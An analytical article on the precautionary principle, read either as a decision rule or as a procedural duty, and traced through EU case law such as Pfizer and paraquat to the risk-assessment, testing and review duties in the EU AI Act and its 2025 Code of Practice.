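# The precautionary principle as a duty to investigate and deliberate, and what it means for AI regulation

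## Two readings of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a principle of environmental and health policy for dangers that science has not yet confirmed. In its best-known form, lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay action against a serious threat. The idea developed in Europe in the 1970s and entered international agreements in the 1980s. It has since been part of disputes over chemicals, food, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

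Lawyers and philosophers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. Many read it as a decision rule, which selects an option, often a ban, based on the possible outcomes of each. Others read it as a procedural duty, which governs how an authority reaches its decision (what evidence it gathers, whom it consults, what reasons it gives, when it reviews the decision) but leaves the outcome open. A regulator who bans a product on a hunch satisfies some versions of the rule but breaches the duty. A regulator may also fulfil the duty by studying a product closely, then break the rule by permitting it.

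### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The most cited wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. When there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures". They are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities".

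The stronger wording came from a private meeting. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, brought 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators to Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The statement in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) drops most of Rio's qualifications. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it doesn't mention cost. It also calls for action even where some causal links lack full scientific proof, whereas the governments at Rio had only ruled out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The Wingspread group put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. They also wanted the process to be "open, informed and democratic", to include people the activity might affect, and to examine "the full range of alternatives, including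 no action".

Commentators tend to rank such texts by strength. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) classes Wingspread as a strong formulation, under which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures, normally prohibitions, at any cost. That reading is harsh, because the statement never mentions prohibition and its last two sentences are about procedure. Rio also has procedural provisions, on public participation (Principle 10) and environmental impact assessment (Principle 17), but they are separate from Principle 15. Neither text settles which of the two readings of the precautionary principle is right.

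### Precaution as a rule for choosing

A decision rule for precaution has to work without probabilities, since the principle is meant for cases where nobody can say how likely the harm is. The usual candidate is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. It needs only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with two options and two scenarios, using higher numbers for better outcomes.

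| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 5 |

The worst outcome is 6 under option 1 and 5 under option 2, so a follower of maximin chooses option 1. That choice gives up 8 points if scenario 1 occurs to gain only 1 point if scenario 2 does. If scenario 1 had a probability of 0.99, option 2 would be worth 14.9 on average and option 1 only 6.99, and maximin would look absurd. Option 1 has the higher average only if the probability of scenario 1 is below one in nine.

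Minimax regret, a rival rule, reverses the choice without using probabilities. It measures how far each option falls short of the best available result in each scenario, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Option 1 can fall short by 8 and option 2 by only 1, so the rule selects option 2. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred this rule as an account of precaution because it gives weight to lost benefits. Sven Ove Hansson replied that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case, and sided with maximin. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel takes their disagreement as a warning that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

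The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save maximin by confining it. Borrowing from John Rawls, he would apply it only under four conditions:

1. Knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

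Whether the example meets the conditions depends on what the numbers stand for. If 5 is an ordinary loss, the third condition fails and maximin does not apply. If 5 is the collapse of a fishery, 6 is its survival, and people care little about the difference between 7 and 15, the rule looks sensible. Gardiner thinks that it fits buying insurance, and that disputes about climate precaution are really about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his rule matches common intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. Steel objects that the decision is easy when all four conditions hold, so several rules agree on it, and that this gives no guidance for cases where the conditions are relaxed.

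A more general objection underlies these disputes. Steel calls it the dilemma objection, and its best-known proponent is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. On a strong version of the principle, any possible risk to health, safety or the environment requires regulation, however speculative the evidence. But regulation carries such risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, and the regulator is paralysed. On a weak version, absence of proof does not justify inaction. Sunstein considers this trivial because everyone already accepts it. Martin Peterson goes further and argues that any serious version contradicts reasonable conditions of rational choice.

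Defenders answer the charge of contradiction by pointing out that most formulations cover only severe harms, and that the risks of acting and of waiting are rarely equal. These points help but do not fully answer the charge. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence does not remove the contradiction either, as Steel notes, because the side effects of a precaution can meet the same standard. The charge of triviality is weaker. Regulators have treated missing proof as a reason to wait, with asbestos among other hazards, and a ban on that excuse would have made a difference. But the ban only rules out one argument for waiting, so an official who follows it still needs some other way to choose.

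### Precaution as a duty about how to decide

The procedural reading starts from that thought. In its minimal version, the principle limits only which arguments count, so nobody may defend delay solely on the ground that the science is incomplete. Peterson proposed a version that limits the options. The decision-maker removes any option that has some chance of an outcome below a fixed floor, then chooses among the rest by other means. In the example, a floor of 5.5 removes option 2, while a floor of 4 removes nothing. This version is therefore close to a decision rule, and its result depends mostly on where the floor is set.

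Other versions assign responsibility for investigating. Alessandra Arcuri would split the burden of proof. Those who want regulation would have to bring some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and those who want approval would have to supply information about their activity. Her reason is that a company allowed to sell a product until someone proves it harmful has a motive not to investigate.

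Joel Tickner's precautionary assessment is the most detailed of these schemes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It has six steps: define the scope of the problem, identify the participants, allocate burdens and responsibilities, analyse the effects on environment and health, assess the alternatives, and only then determine the precautionary action. The decision is provisional, and the authority revises it as understanding grows. Katie Steele's *The precautionary principle* (2006) defends a related view, that the principle is best understood as guidance for setting up a decision problem and does not change the standard rules for solving it.

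Applying Tickner's steps to the table of two options raises questions that don't arise under maximin. An authority under a procedural duty would ask who supplied the four numbers and on what evidence, whether the people who enjoy the 15 are the same people who suffer the 5, and whether anyone has consulted them. It would look for a third scenario, worse than either, and for a third option that keeps most of the 15 without the 5. It would decide who has to produce the missing data. It would also try to learn how likely the scenarios are. This may be easier than it sounds, because anyone content to compare expected values needs to establish only whether the chance of scenario 1 is above or below one in nine. The authority may then choose either option, but it must explain its choice and reconsider it when the evidence changes.

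Per Sandin identifies the weakness of a procedural precautionary principle. Its requirements to consult, investigate, assign burdens and compare alternatives are varied, and officials must meet most of them anyway under other legal, moral and rational principles. A procedural precautionary principle would soon become indistinguishable from these other principles, and the word "precaution" adds nothing if it only means deciding well.

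Steel replies by reuniting procedure with evidence and choice in a three-part principle. The first part is a constraint on all decision-making: uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. This counts against relying on cost-benefit analysis where nobody has usable probabilities. The second is a template with three blanks: if a threat meets [harm condition] under [knowledge condition], take [precaution]. The third, proportionality, governs how to fill the blanks. The completed version must not also recommend against its own precaution, and among the measures that pass this test, the cheapest should be chosen. In practice, one sets a safety target, counts failure to meet it as the harm, and then adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that does not produce a contradiction.

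This answers Sandin's complaint, and it handles Sunstein's paralysis better than a bare threshold does, because it excludes any version of the principle that would prohibit its own remedy. But what remains is no longer purely procedural, because it determines which measures to take. The formula also doesn't supply the safety target, so someone has to set it, and in environmental and health law that is very often an unelected official.

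### Fisher on what a public body is for

Elizabeth Fisher, a professor of environmental law at Oxford, has studied how officials like this one apply the principle. *Is the precautionary principle justiciable?* (Fisher, 2001) examines whether courts can apply it, a question that any legal reading has to address. Her *Precaution, law and principles of good administration* (2005) argues that, in law, precaution concerns how an authority reaches its decisions. The principle therefore can't be interpreted in isolation, because its content depends on the surrounding legal culture, and above all on what people there regard as good administration, about which they often disagree. She found contradictory ideas of good administration in the European Union, and traced them to rival assumptions about how to solve risk problems, the ambiguous nature of European administration, worries about accountability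 after then-recent food scandals, and the pressure of trade rules.

The book that followed, Fisher's *Risk Regulation and Administrative Constitutionalism* (2007), draws on five bodies of legal argument, from Britain, the United States, Australia, the World Trade Organization and the EU. Fisher argues that public disputes over technological risk are fundamentally disputes over the legitimacy of public administration. In her view, nearly every regime combines expertise and participation, and regimes differ in how they define them. She therefore rejects the common picture of a choice between rule by experts and rule by participation. Each of two definitions of expertise tends to occur with a particular definition of participation, and she builds a model around each pair.

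In the rational-instrumental model, a public body is a tool that carries out the legislature's instructions by set methods. In the deliberative-constitutive model, the legislature creates a partly independent institution and trusts it to use real discretion in working on a problem. The contrast below follows *Food Safety Crises as Crises in Administrative Constitutionalism* (Fisher, 2010) and *The Enlightenment of Administrative Law* (Shapiro, Fisher and Wagner, 2012).

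| | Rational-instrumental | Deliberative-constitutive |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | As little as possible; statute, analytical method and the representation of interests hold it down | Wide and continuing; the body's founding structure and its own deliberation hold it in bounds |
| Expertise | Strict application of scientific and economic methods | Methods plus professional judgement, adapted to the problem |
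| Participation | Groups state fixed preferences and the body acts as umpire | Participants may change their views; the body leads the discussion and decides |
| Accountability | Reviewers check that the body kept to its statute and its method | Reviewers have to engage with the substance of the decision |

The models help explain why the two readings of precaution persist. People who see a regulator as a tool will want the principle to have a fixed trigger and response, so that others can check whether the regulator obeyed. Those who see it as a deliberating institution will distrust a formula and expect the principle to shape how the regulator deliberates.

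A Canadian dispute shows the two outlooks in conflict. The cement company Lafarge wanted to burn tyres at a plant in Bath, Ontario. The province's environment ministry approved the plan on the same day that it proposed a two-year ban on tyre burning everywhere else, because too little was known about the effects. A tribunal gave objectors leave to appeal, a court upheld the tribunal, and Lafarge dropped the plan. Gordian (2014), in *Contesting Risk, Precaution and Legitimacy*, sorted the arguments by Fisher's models. Nearly all the objectors who had lawyers argued in deliberative-constitutive terms throughout, and Lafarge in rational-instrumental ones. The ministry argued mostly in deliberative-constitutive terms before the tribunal and in rational-instrumental terms in court, which suggests that a public body can change how it describes its own role to suit the forum.

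### The Southwood Working Party

Fisher's most telling example is the British government's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease. A government laboratory identified the first case in 1986. In early 1988 senior officials proposed to slaughter infected cattle and compensate their owners, although they admitted they did not know where the disease came from, how it spread or whether people could catch it. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, would not act without advice from the Chief Medical Officer, who recommended an expert committee. The committee, known as the Southwood Working Party, had four eminent scientists as members, none of whom specialised in the family of diseases that includes BSE.

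The group met a few times and reported in February 1989, in fewer than twenty pages plus appendices. Its members made no quantitative risk assessment. They judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health, but added that if they were wrong "the implications would be extremely serious". They considered the report preliminary and hoped that research would soon supersede it. In Fisher's terms, their approach was deliberative-constitutive.

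Ministers and officials read the report the other way. One minister called it a "bible". The Chief Veterinary Officer later described it as a risk assessment, a term the members had never used for it, and said he had no reason or responsibility to question its conclusion. Yet officials could see gaps. The members had not considered slaughterhouse practices. They had advised manufacturers to keep cattle thymus and offal out of baby food, but no manufacturer put thymus in baby food, and if infected offal endangered babies, it was not obvious why adults were safe. Officials asked Southwood what he had meant, although they could have examined the problem themselves. This led to a wider ban on certain offal in human food, which Fisher considers eminently sensible. But most officials presented the ban as a way to carry out the report's advice, and many thought it unnecessary because the report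 contained no basis for it. The government kept assuring the public that beef was safe until 20 March 1996, when another expert committee advised that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation for a new and fatal human disease.

Fisher attributes the failure more to a naive pursuit of good administration than to scheming. The evidence does not fully distinguish between these explanations. The ministry was responsible for farmers' interests as well as public health, so it had its own reasons to defend beef and treat a reassuring sentence as final. But Fisher's account explains why officials who saw the flaws felt they had no standing to act on them, which political interest alone does not.

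The case also suggests that procedural precaution takes more than completing a checklist. The government convened experts, obtained a report and followed its recommendations, but it did not treat the caveat as an instruction to keep investigating.

Fisher does not claim that the deliberative-constitutive model would have cured this, and she thinks neither model is perfect. The rational-instrumental model favours control over solving the problem, while the deliberative-constitutive model gives unelected officials a power that may usurp the legislature's. It is also hard for reviewers to tell whether an official got a decision right when it rests on deliberation and judgement. If the precautionary principle is a duty of this kind, a court that enforces it needs something in the process that judges can check. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance had to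 say what that was.

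## What the EU courts require: the Pfizer judgment and after

### How virginiamycin lost its authorisation

For some thirty years, European farmers gave pigs and poultry very small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin because it made the animals grow faster on less feed. Doctors did not use virginiamycin, but it belongs to the streptogramins, a family that includes two human medicines. Doctors expected to need those two more as hospital bacteria became resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment. The fear was that bacteria in treated animals would develop resistance to the whole family and pass it to bacteria that infect people. Both sides in the later lawsuit, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, accepted that nobody had proved this happened.

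Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. It used a safeguard clause in the EU directive on feed additives, which let a member state suspend an authorised product based on new information or a reassessment of existing information. The Danish veterinary laboratory conceded there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not prescribe streptogramins, but warned that they might one day have to. Sweden, which could keep its own restrictions on such antibiotics only until the end of 1998, asked for virginiamycin to be withdrawn across the EU.

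The European Commission put the question to its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN). In an opinion of 10 July 1998, the committee found no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to those in the human gut, and no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in livestock, but thought a full assessment impossible without data on how much resistance was being transferred. It was confident that no harm would occur while researchers collected the data.

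A week later Denmark produced a new study in which researchers had observed a resistance gene, satA, pass between strains of the bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* in the guts of live rats. In November SCAN recorded in its minutes, without explanation, that the study provided no new information.

The Commission proposed a ban anyway. A committee of member-state representatives could not agree on it, so the proposal went to the Council, where national ministers sit. On 17 December 1998 the Council withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. It described the ban as an interim measure and told the Commission to re-examine it by the end of 2000 in light of new research. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued the following month in the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts and now called the General Court. The court's president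 refused to suspend the ban in the meantime because economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the Court of Justice's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). On 11 September 2002 the court dismissed Pfizer's action in a judgment of 519 paragraphs.

### The test and the rat study

The EU treaty named the precautionary principle but did not define it (paragraph 117), so the judges had to work out what it meant. They drew on the Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* of February 2000. There the Commission assigned risk assessment to scientists and risk management to politicians, and confined precaution to risk management. It also promised that precautionary measures would be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and that it would first examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Communication appeared more than a year after the ban and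 could not bind the Council retroactively, but the judges treated it as codifying the law as it already stood (paragraph 149).

Under the resulting test, an authority may act before anyone has proved that a danger is real or how serious it is (paragraph 139), but not on a purely hypothetical risk that rests on untested conjecture (paragraph 143). The data available at the time must adequately support its concern (paragraph 144). The judges rejected Pfizer's argument that the institutions should have to show that harm was probable. The rat study is an example of evidence that falls between conjecture and proof. It provided evidence that the resistance gene could move between bacteria inside a living mammal, but not that the gene moved from livestock to people, let alone that any patient had become untreatable.

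The authority must also obtain a scientific assessment before it acts (paragraph 155), from experts whose advice meets standards of excellence, independence and transparency (paragraph 159). The assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow (paragraph 162). A complete assessment can take years, and the authority may act urgently without one against a risk it considers unacceptable (paragraph 160).

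The Council nearly failed this requirement because no qualified body had advised it on the rat study. Olivier Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), a commentary on the judgment, explains how the judges dealt with this. SCAN's minute was not a scientific opinion, since the committee had not followed its own rules of procedure and had given no reasons. The discussion among member-state representatives did not count either, because they were not independent and did not publish their analysis. The institutions could therefore rely on the study only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. The judges found that such circumstances existed. SCAN's July opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had left the institutions "sufficiently well informed" to evaluate the study themselves. This finding was generous to the institutions, and it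 meant that comments Pfizer had made to oppose the ban helped excuse the missing advice.

Expert advice does not bind the authority. The judges wrote that SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility (paragraph 201). An institution that disregards an opinion must still explain why, in a statement of reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion" (paragraph 199). It may accept parts of the experts' analysis and reject their conclusion (paragraph 200). The Council did roughly this when it built on SCAN's account of the problem but disagreed about whether to wait. The rat study was relevant to that disagreement, since SCAN had complained of a lack of new evidence on transfer. The November minute contained no reasoning, so it gave the Council no scientific argument to match.

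Deciding how much risk is too much is a political choice (paragraph 151). The authority may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive carries none (paragraphs 145 and 152). Protection must be high, but it need not be the highest that is technically possible. In setting the level, the authority may consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be, and how concrete the risk looks on current knowledge (paragraph 153). The level it chooses affects how much evidence is enough. The judges accepted that resistance is "virtually irreversible", so the Council did not have to wait for human data before relying on an experiment in rats. If resistance faded once farmers stopped using the drug, a regulator might sensibly wait. It made no difference that doctors rarely used streptogramins, or that the infections mainly struck patients with weak immune systems.

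Under the last part of the test, the judges will annul a complex scientific judgment only for manifest error, misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion (paragraph 169). They declined to decide which side's scientists were right about the rats. The institutions had to show that a thorough assessment had given them enough scientific material to conclude that virginiamycin posed a risk (paragraph 165), but they did not have to prove that it was dangerous. A measure must also be proportionate, meaning no more burdensome than its aim requires, but in agricultural policy the judges reject only a manifestly inappropriate measure, and they upheld the ban.

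### Alpharma and the duty to consult

On the same day the court decided *Alpharma v Council* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The scientific basis was thinner in this case because the Commission had never obtained an opinion from SCAN on bacitracin zinc. The judges repeated that an authority may act without an opinion from the competent scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances (paragraph 213). They again found that the institutions had been entitled to do so, because they could rely on SCAN's opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports from international and national bodies.

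Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), which reproduces the court's press release, gives the reasoning. The Council had banned from feed the whole class of antibiotics that doctors also used, and the court accepted this "horizontal" approach without requiring a separate opinion on each one. The court had good reason to accept it, because the World Health Organization and other specialist bodies had already recommended phasing out the use of these antibiotics in feed. Still, the judges announced a strict rule on consultation and excused a breach of it in both of the first two cases. The duty that remains is to have scientific material as good as an expert opinion, whoever supplies it.

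*Alpharma* also shows that the duty has little to do with participation. The judges held that the right to be heard does not extend to a procedure that leads to a general rule, even where the rule directly affects a particular company (paragraph 388). Pfizer did send written comments and meet officials, but the test does not require the open process that the Wingspread group wanted. The court's guarantees concern expert advice and the giving of reasons, and farmers, patients and manufacturers benefit from them only indirectly.

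### How far the duty is procedural

The judges called a thorough, independent assessment an important "procedural guarantee" against arbitrary measures (paragraph 172). Their test also limits what ministers may decide, however well they deliberate. Ministers may not ban a product because of a hypothetical risk, aim for zero risk or adopt a manifestly disproportionate measure. There is also a limit on how much risk they may accept, because the treaty requires a high level of health protection.

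These limits are wide, however. The Council could probably have followed SCAN's advice on virginiamycin and waited. The judges left the authority to choose between acting on the available science and waiting for better science (paragraph 161). Where both a ban and a delay would be lawful, the law mostly constrains the evidence and reasons for the decision. So the duty is mainly procedural, with some substantive limits. *When EU Courts meet science* (2024), a study of the case law since *Pfizer*, finds that the line between procedural and substantive review sometimes blurs, and considers the risk that judges will act as "super-experts".

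Vesco Paskalev's *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (2012) gives the most favourable account of the judgment. He argues that the court checked whether the Council's conclusions followed from its evidence but did not reassess the science itself. He contrasts this with *FEDESA* (1990), in which the Court of Justice, the higher court, used the same formula of manifest error but applied it lightly, in about 50 paragraphs. In his reading, *Pfizer* left the Council a wide choice of outcomes but required it to justify its choice rigorously. This distinction helps explain an old dispute among commentators. Joseph Corkin, who was looking at the range of permitted outcomes, thought the court had set the evidential bar so low that the institutions could make almost any regulation safe from review. Damian Chalmers thought the burden too heavy because he was looking at the work needed to defend an outcome.

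Fisher was much more critical. According to Paskalev's account of her 2007 book, she saw *Pfizer* and the cases after it as a move towards what she calls the rational-instrumental model, in which strict method replaces deliberation, and feared that this would make the institutions less able to respond to the unexpected. She also found that the judges did not analyse the scientific uncertainties with particular care, whereas Paskalev admires their rigour. Paskalev replies that if the court had adopted the rational-instrumental model, it would have struck down the ban, because the Council had departed from SCAN's opinion.

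Paskalev's reply is only half convincing. A court can uphold one ban and still teach officials that disagreeing with their experts is dangerous. Paskalev says that the institutions responded by creating more expert agencies and "effectively never" departed from their advice again, the effect Fisher worried about. But "effectively never" is too strong, as his own discussion of *Gowan* (2010) shows. In that case the Commission had severely restricted the pesticide fenarimol, although its earlier risk assessment and draft proposal had indicated little harm. The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (2011) objected that the judges had accepted the appeal to precaution without asking whether the Commission had conducted its analysis properly. According to Paskalev, the judges never examined whether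 the Commission could change its position without new reasons, a question the *Pfizer* judges would have pressed.

The American scholars Gary Marchant and Kenneth Mossman had already made a broader attack. They accept that some precaution is prudent, but they consider the precautionary principle potentially reckless and accuse the EU courts of applying it arbitrarily. *Pfizer* is a partial answer, because it gave an undefined principle a structure that a company can use to challenge a ban. *Gowan* supports the accusation, because that structure helps a company much less when judges do not check each step of an authority's reasoning. The inconsistency there is in how closely courts apply the test, which a clearer definition of precaution would not fix.

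### Annulments in both directions

If the duty constrains anyone, authorities should sometimes lose, and not only when they ban things. They have lost in both directions.

In *Sweden v Commission* (T-229/04), decided in July 2007, the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. The court found that the Commission had failed to examine the evidence, because its documents recorded no sign that paraquat damaged the nervous system but did not address studies linking it to Parkinson's disease. The court also found against the approval on substantive grounds, partly because a field study in Guatemala had measured a worker's exposure above the acceptable limit. It held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety is in principle enough to refuse approval, even if it does not resolve the uncertainty.

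Here the precautionary principle helped to overturn a permission, whereas in *Pfizer* it had permitted caution. The judges' task was easier because an exposure limit had been exceeded, and challengers may struggle without a figure of that kind. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that when someone challenges a measure as too lax, the EU courts look for a breach of a quantitative threshold. The article considers this approach legally tenable but says that it cannot do justice to the true nature of precaution. The difficulty is that the less anyone knows about a danger, the less likely a regulator is to have set a numerical limit for it.

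In *BASF Agro v Commission* (T-584/13), by contrast, the General Court ruled against the Commission. In May 2018 it annulled restrictions that the Commission had placed on the insecticide fipronil in 2013 because of risks to bees. The Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting, although it had promised to do so in its own Communication. The failure was procedural, and a ban with the same content might have survived if officials had made that comparison first. On the same day the court upheld similar restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides, where it found that the Commission had made the assessment.

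The two annulments had very different effects. Paraquat did not return to the EU market. Fipronil's approval had already expired in 2017, so when BASF won its case after nearly five years, it had little left to sell. A duty that judges enforce after a decision has been made gives an authority a reason to prepare its decisions properly, but it may do little for anyone harmed by a bad decision in the meantime.

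*Blaise* (C-616/17) applied the principle to a whole system of approval. Paulini's *Fact or Fiction* traces the case to activists who damaged weedkillers containing glyphosate in a shop in Ariège, in the south of France. They pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle before the criminal court in Foix, which asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation was precautionary enough. One complaint was that manufacturers supply the safety studies on their own products. In October 2019 the Court of Justice found nothing to invalidate the regulation. It held that a company may be responsible for testing its product, provided that public authorities assess the results independently, take account of other reliable evidence and do not automatically give the company's studies the greatest weight. Industry can therefore share the duty to investigate, but the authority remains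 responsible for judging what industry submits.

In August 2025, in another case that depended on a rat study, the Court of Justice upheld the General Court's annulment of the EU's classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled as a powder. The case (C-71/23 P) concerned the rules on chemical classification and not the precautionary principle, but the standard of review was much the same. The EU's expert committee had relied on an experiment in which rats breathed in the dust, but it had not accounted for the density of the clumped particles when it calculated how heavily the dust had loaded the rats' lungs. The Court of Justice agreed that omitting this relevant factor justified the annulment, but it also found that the General Court had gone too far into the science in part of its reasoning. Judges may check whether the experts considered everything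 relevant, but may not redo the calculation themselves.

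## What the duty would ask of AI regulators and developers

In the antibiotic and pesticide cases, a public institution made the decision and had to defend it in court. Under AI law, by contrast, developers test their own systems, some of the organisations that use those systems must consider the effects on people, and public authorities mostly examine what the developers and organisations submit.

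### Precaution in the text of the AI Act

The EU's main AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in June 2024 (European Parliament and Council, 2024), does not name the precautionary principle. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) write in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* that no EU digital policy of the last decade formally invokes it. Parliament had called for precaution in AI in a 2020 resolution. In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), Amodio compares the Act with that resolution and finds only one explicitly precautionary measure, the Article 5 ban on practices such as social scoring.

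The omission does not settle whether the duty applies to AI. EU courts treat precaution as a general principle of law and have never specified in advance which technologies it covers. But the judgments that established the duty concern health and the environment, so a litigant who asked a court to apply *Pfizer* to the Commission's handling of an AI model would be making a new argument.

One official document on AI, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, does name the principle. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. A recital in its safety chapter recognises the importance of precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and concludes that companies should take the direction of research into account when they look for risks. This treats precaution as a duty to investigate, but only companies that sign the Code accept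 that duty.

### High-risk systems

The Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades exams, ranks job applicants or helps to run an electricity grid. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must manage the system's risks throughout its life. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the provider first lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, such as ranking women below men with the same experience. It estimates how serious they are in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, for instance when a hurried recruiter rejects everyone below a certain score. After release, it checks data from actual use for risks it missed. It must adopt measures against the risks it finds, test the tool against metrics set in advance, and be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

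Article 27 separately requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could follow, who will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong, then send the result to a national authority. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public employment office would therefore have to assess the ranking tool, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not. A recital encourages deployers to involve the people affected, but the article doesn't require it.

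Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Lawmakers said their changes left the level of protection intact, but that is hard to accept when, for sixteen months, an employment office may use a ranking tool that nobody has had to assess under either article. Lawmakers treated incomplete standards as a reason to wait, whereas the court in *Pfizer* allowed an authority to act before the science was complete.

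### The most capable general-purpose models

The duties that already apply concern general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The law presumes that a model belongs to it if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Under Article 55, the provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
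- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The Code of Practice turns these short clauses into procedure. Signatories must always examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. For each model, they also send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its remaining risk acceptable. This report resembles the statement of reasons in *Pfizer*, but a company writes it, and the public sees at most a summary.

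Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. According to Amodio, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the third draft had made important categories of risk optional and shifted responsibility away from developers. Their letter dates from March 2025, before the final text, so it is better evidence of industry's influence on the drafting than of what signatories now have to do.

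The closest counterpart to the committee that advised on virginiamycin is the Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can therefore start an inquiry without waiting for officials to ask a question, which the virginiamycin committee did not do. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

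Under Article 112, the Act also requires a yearly review of its high-risk list and of the bans in Article 5. Article 7 empowers the Commission to add uses to the list, or remove them, according to criteria that include the severity and reversibility of harm. The 2026 amendment cites the review duty in adding two bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They also cover systems whose makers never intended such images, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and reasonable safeguards are missing. The bans were a useful correction, but lawmakers added them after "nudification" apps had spread.

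| Part of the duty | Who carries it | Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risks of a high-risk system | Provider | Art. 9 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assess effects on people's rights | Public bodies and some private deployers | Art. 27 | Applies from December 2027 |
| Test the most capable models and report incidents | Provider | Art. 55 | In force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
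| Warn of a dangerous model | Scientific panel | Art. 90 | In force since August 2026 |
| Review the list of bans | Commission | Art. 112 | Two bans added in 2026 |

Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the general-purpose rules.

### Who has to produce the evidence

In *Pfizer*, public bodies did most of the assessment. The developer of an advanced AI model is often the only party able to test it before release, because only the developer has the model, the computing power and the records of how people use it.

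Arcuri argues that a company has little motive to investigate unless it must show that its product is safe, which supports giving developers this work. The AI Act applies only part of her idea. A pesticide maker needs approval, so missing data hurts its application. The provider of a general-purpose model must investigate and document, but it does not need approval, so a gap in its evidence does not by itself keep the model off the market. The provider has an incentive to produce a file that the AI Office will accept, and unwelcome findings are a burden because it has to act on them. Rules on testing methods and outside evaluators therefore matter more here than under an approval system.

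Vargas and De Gregorio similarly compare digital regulation with food and drug regulation. Food and drug companies also generate the data on their own products, but public agencies keep decisive authority through approval and compulsory disclosure. Digital regulation leaves authorities in a "structurally reactive position", dependent on what dominant companies tell them. In *Blaise*, the Court of Justice accepted company studies on condition that public authorities assess them independently. The Commission's power to run its own model evaluations partly meets that condition, provided that it has the staff and access to use it.

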